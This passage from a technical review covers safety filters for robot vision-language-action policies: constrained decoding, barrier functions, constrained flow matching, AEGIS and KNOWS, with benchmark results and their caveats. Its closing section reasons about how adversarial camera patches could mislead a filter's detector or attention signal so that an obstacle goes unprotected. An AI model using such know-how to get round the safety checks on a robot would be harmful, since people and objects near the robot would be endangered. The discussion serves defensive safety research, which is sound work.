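These navigation policies choose from the same six movement actions, so the software can simulate every one. OpenVLA represents each action as seven tokens with 256 possible values each, which gives about $7 \times 10^{16}$ possible actions. That is too many to simulate, so software would have to mask one token at a time. Masking is simple for a limit on one axis, such as a minimum height above the table, but harder for a limit that depends on several axes at once.

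Suppose the combined horizontal movement may not exceed 0.5. The head first generates 0.48 for the left-right command, which the software allows because it is within the limit. But this token rules out most values for the forward-back command, which must now stay between -0.14 and 0.14 even if the policy would otherwise have output a much larger value.

Masking one token at a time can also distort the policy's preferences. Imagine that a policy is equally likely to choose left or right, and that only 1% of its next-token probability is safe after "left", compared with 99% after "right". Reweighting complete actions would give "left" a probability of

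$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.99} = 0.01$$

Masking token by token leaves it at 0.5, because both first tokens have a safe continuation. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) addresses this bias in language models. One remedy it discusses is to generate a batch of sequences, reweight them and resample from the batch.

FAST tokens make the problem worse, because a single token doesn't correspond to a fixed position in space. In the earlier example, the integer 21 for the constant wave decodes to a steady command of 0.297. If a later token sets the next-slowest wave to 21 as well, the command falls from about 0.72 to about -0.12. If it sets that wave to -21, the command rises from about -0.12 to about 0.72. Software can't compute where the arm will be until it has the whole sequence. It could generate several complete chunks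 and discard the unsafe ones, but this takes more time.

These difficulties follow from how the two tokenizers work. Neither team tested constrained decoding on OpenVLA or a FAST policy, so it is unknown how much these difficulties would matter on a real arm.

A policy can also learn to take the rule as an input. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of π0.5 to read an STL formula along with the instruction. In simulated drone flights, the new version satisfied the formulas 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points more often than the original policy, while success at the main task fell by at most 1.8 points. The method works with a flow-matching head and needs no second policy at run time, but it doesn't guarantee that the drone will obey the formula.

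### Limiting how fast a gap can close

Continuous heads have no list of tokens to mask, so the methods for them usually work with distances. They rely on a control barrier function $B$, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For collisions, $B$ can be the gap between the gripper and an obstacle, minus a safety margin. The software then requires

$$B_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_t$$

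where $\gamma$ is the largest share of the gap that the robot may close in one step.

If the gap is 0.10 m and may shrink by at most 20% per step, the next gap must be at least 0.08 m. If the policy outputs a move of 0.05 m towards the obstacle, the software cuts it to 0.02 m. The next move can be at most 0.016 m, and after ten steps at the limit the gap is still about 0.011 m. The arm slows down as it approaches and never touches the obstacle. Sideways movement along a flat obstacle doesn't close the gap, so the software doesn't restrict it.

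A larger $\gamma$ lets the policy move more freely but delays the correction. If the gap could shrink by 90% per step, the 0.05 m move would go through unchanged.

### Correcting a chunk during denoising

A filter that checks one action at a time may notice a collision too late to avoid it smoothly. In July 2026, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, used the fact that π0.5 plans ten actions at once. After each denoising step, their software adds up the planned movements to predict the gripper's next ten positions. If any of them breaks the barrier condition, it finds the smallest correction $c$ to the whole chunk:

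$$\min_c \lVert c \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}, \quad j = 1, \dots, 10$$

Here $B_j$ is the barrier value at the $j$-th predicted position after the correction. Adding the best correction $c^*$ to the usual update gives

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, h) + c^*$$

The network therefore starts the next denoising step from the corrected chunk. Finding a correction takes less than a millisecond.

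Looking ahead lets the software spread a correction over several actions. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, as in English and colleagues' tests, the gap is 100 mm, and the policy plans four 30 mm moves towards the obstacle. A single-action filter allows the first three moves and cuts the fourth to 9 mm. A filter that checks all four together can instead shorten each by about 6 mm.

Feeding the correction back into the network can help too, but only if the policy has learned another way to do the task. Suppose the ideal velocity field has routes at -0.4 and +0.4, and a rule limits the command to -0.1 or less. Without the rule, a path that starts at 0.05 ends at about 0.37. A filter applied afterwards would move the command to -0.1, which satisfies the rule but isn't a route any demonstrator took. If the software instead corrects every denoising step, the path crosses to the left side early and the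 later steps carry it to -0.4, a demonstrated route.

Now suppose 0.30 is the only demonstrated command and the limit is 0.20. The last denoising step moves the command to 0.30 whatever the earlier steps did, and the software cuts it to 0.20. A filter applied once at the end would give the same result.

### The evidence from SafeLIBERO

English and colleagues tested their method on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two levels, with 50 runs at each, for a total of 1,600 runs. The obstacle stands near the target object at the first level and blocks the arm's path at the second. A collision doesn't end the run, so a robot can knock something over and still succeed at its task.

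The single-action filter in the comparison is AEGIS, which Hu and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark. All three rows use π0.5:

| Method | Runs without a collision | Task success | Task success, Long suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.69% | 50.88% | 35.75% |
| AEGIS, one action at a time | 77.85% | 68.13% | 43.75% |
| Constrained flow matching | 82.81% | 81.62% | 76.75% |

Both methods prevent most collisions and raise task success. Hu and colleagues observed that a policy without a filter often knocks an obstacle to where it hides or blocks the target.

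The advantage of constrained flow matching over AEGIS is less certain. The AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues published, so English and colleagues probably didn't rerun AEGIS. AEGIS had to find the obstacle with cameras, while constrained flow matching received exact positions from the simulator. The exact positions alone could explain the five-point difference in collisions.

The time limits also seem to differ. Hu and colleagues stopped runs after 300 steps, or 550 on the Long suite. English and colleagues report averages of up to 484 steps on Object tasks and 581 on Long tasks, both above those limits. Their robot therefore had longer to finish, which may account for part of its higher success rate.

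Their method also combines two changes, looking ten actions ahead and returning the corrections to the network. Testing a filter that checks the whole chunk once, after the last denoising step, would show how much each change contributes.

### Filtering the finished action

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, describe a filter of this kind. It takes the finished chunk and looks for a safe one that stays close to it and changes smoothly from action to action. With $u_k$ as the filtered actions and $\bar u_k$ as the policy's own, it minimizes

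$$\sum_k \lVert u_k - \bar u_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert u_k - u_{k-1} \rVert^2 + \rho_s \sum_k \xi_k$$

subject to $B_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)B_k - \xi_k$ and $\xi_k \ge 0$. The weight $\lambda$ discourages jerky corrections. The slack $\xi_k$ lets the filter break the limit at a cost set by $\rho_s$, so that it can always return an answer. In the example with a 0.10 m gap and a 20% limit, a slack of 0.01 m would let the gap fall to 0.07 m instead of 0.08 m. The filter therefore discourages unsafe movement but doesn't rule it out.

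The evidence for this filter is a single demonstration on a real arm running π0. The arm had to move a bowl to a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. It knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter. Cui and colleagues don't report how often the filter works.

Most of the paper concerns its benchmark, which has 75 tasks involving clutter, people, hands holding objects, awkward grasps and dangerous instructions. It also provides 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for training. In tests with unfamiliar hands and objects in the way, policies trained on these demonstrations still collided: π0.5, which has a flow-matching head, in 10.0% of runs, and OpenVLA-OFT, which has a regression head, in 11.7%. A motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene had no collisions in the same test. Safe demonstrations therefore don't remove the need for a filter with either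 type of head.

AEGIS also works on finished actions, but one at a time. A vision-language model reads the instruction and names the obstacle most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds the obstacle in the image, and depth measurements give its position and shape. The software encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and calculates the gap between them. It then finds the command closest to the policy's that keeps the gap from closing too fast. This last step takes about 0.36 milliseconds.

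Such a filter needs only a command, so it can work with any head. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a safety layer for any generalist policy, which uses ATACOM to restrict the robot to actions that lead to safe states. Hu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT only without AEGIS, so they have no results for their filter on a regression head.

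A regression head also gives a filter less information about alternative actions. In the obstacle example, the head may output 0, which sends the arm straight into the obstacle. A filter that blocks commands from -0.2 to 0.2 would move this output to either -0.2 or +0.2, which are equally close. With a token head, the filter could also use the probabilities, which favor the demonstrated routes at -0.4 and +0.4. If the filter limits only the approach speed, the arm may stop in front of the obstacle instead of going around it.

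### Obstacles that move

AEGIS runs its vision-language model only at the start of a task, because the model is too slow to run in every control cycle. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called KNOWS that updates continuously. It tracks every object with a fast segmentation model and treats all of them as obstacles except the one the robot is supposed to handle.

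KNOWS identifies that object from the policy's own attention. Transformers have many attention heads, small units that control how much each part of the input influences the rest and are unrelated to the action head. Park and colleagues found one in π0.5 that reliably focuses on the object the arm is approaching. KNOWS adds up this head's attention to each object over recent images and divides it by the object's visible area, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The filter treats everything as an obstacle if no object scores clearly highest, and it stops the arm if no safe action exists.

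They extended SafeLIBERO with a third level, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the task. The baseline filter receives the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The table shows their results for π0.5, averaged over the four suites. A safe success is a run in which the robot completes the task without a collision.

| Level | No filter: collisions | Fixed position: collisions | KNOWS: collisions | Fixed position: safe success | KNOWS: safe success |
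|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| In the path | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

With static obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than the filter given exact starting positions. With moving obstacles, that filter, which stayed fixed, was almost useless, while KNOWS caused about as many collisions as it had with static ones. KNOWS added 49 milliseconds to each cycle, just within the 50 available. Reading the attention took less than 1 millisecond, and tracking the objects took most of the rest.

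A regression or token policy built on a transformer may have a similar attention head, but Park and colleagues tested only π0.5.

### What the guarantees assume

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. These conditions aren't always met, and 22% of the runs in their main test had a collision. They mostly blame the perception system, which sometimes picks the wrong object, puts it in the wrong place or underestimates its size. To remove noise, AEGIS also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's center. Some of these may belong to the object, so the ellipsoid may not fully enclose it.

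Constrained flow matching still had collisions in 17% of runs when given exact obstacle positions, so perception can't be the only problem. Its barrier covers only the gripper, so other parts of the arm, such as the elbow, can still hit things. Its simple shapes don't always leave enough clearance, and it assumes that the gripper moves exactly as commanded. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) extend this kind of protection to more of the robot's body.

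KNOWS also assumes that obstacles are stationary, since it uses each object's latest position but not its speed. If the gap is 0.10 m and the arm uses its full allowance of 0.02 m while a hand moves 0.03 m towards it, the gap falls to 0.05 m, below the intended 0.08 m. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin and don't claim a formal guarantee.

Yüksel and Aksaray's proof requires an exact model of the robot's motion and a rule that the second policy can satisfy from the starting position. Their software also needs a map of the building and the location of every region in the rule. Their perfect record comes from simulations that met these conditions. If a wheel slipped on a real floor, the robot could have no allowed action left, and the software would hand control to the second policy with no guarantee that it could still succeed.

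*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) reviews research on robot manipulation and separates formal guarantees from statistical and experimental evidence. It finds limited evidence for methods that intervene while a policy is generating its actions. The SafeLIBERO results fit this assessment because they show a large drop in collisions but don't establish a limit on how many will remain.

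All these methods also need a rule about positions, distances or times. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes such physical limits from the question of whether an action is appropriate in its context. A barrier can keep the gripper away from a cooktop, but it can't distinguish a pan, which belongs there, from a power bank, which doesn't.

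### After the correction

A correction can leave the robot in a position its training never covered. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the arm over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the demonstrations. The policy then moved erratically and never returned to its task.

The effect is clearest in long tasks. When Hu and colleagues let π0.5 control the gripper's rotation as well as its position, AEGIS raised success on the Goal suite from 60.0% to 82.8% but lowered it on the Long suite from 54.3% to 46.3%. On Long tasks with an obstacle in the path, KNOWS lowered success from 47.0% to 35.0%. A filter helps by preventing collisions that would disrupt the task, but each correction can also cause the policy to make errors, and there are more chances for this in a long task.

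English and colleagues argue that correcting during denoising reduces this problem because the network can adapt the rest of its plan. Their Long-suite result supports this, though time limits and perception differed. But the network was trained on mixtures of noise and demonstrated actions, so a heavily corrected chunk may be unlike anything in its training data. Adding demonstrations that start from corrected positions, as Hu and colleagues suggest, would help with any action head.

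### When the camera is under attack

A filter can still block a collision when an adversarial patch misleads the policy, if the patch doesn't also mislead the filter. Hu, Park, English and their colleagues didn't test any attacks, so whether a patch would mislead a given filter has to be inferred from the inputs that filter uses.

AEGIS uses ordinary camera images to choose and locate its obstacle. A printed patch wouldn't change the measured depth of a vase, but it could cause the detector to mislocate the vase, and the filter would then protect the wrong region. One patch might not fool both the policy and the detector, since they are separate networks, but an attacker could optimize it against both.

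KNOWS is more exposed because it depends on the policy's own attention. DRIFT's patch attracted much of the attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction. If a patch drew the attention of KNOWS's chosen head to a vase, the filter would mistake the vase for the target and stop treating it as an obstacle. Corrupted weights could cause the same error.

Constrained flow matching took its obstacle positions from the simulator, so no patch could have affected its barrier in those tests. On a real robot, the positions would have to come from sensors. Yüksel and Aksaray's software uses a stored map and the robot's estimated position, so a patch could change where the policy directs the robot but not which rooms are forbidden. If the robot also uses its camera to estimate its position, a patch could interfere with the constraint by corrupting that estimate.

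Some attacks can succeed without fooling the filter. DRIFT makes the gripper close too early, but KNOWS passes gripper commands through unchanged, and constrained flow matching corrects only the gripper's movement through space. An arm frozen by FreezeVLA satisfies every rule against collisions. A rule with a deadline could catch the freeze, because standing still would eventually make the deadline impossible to meet.
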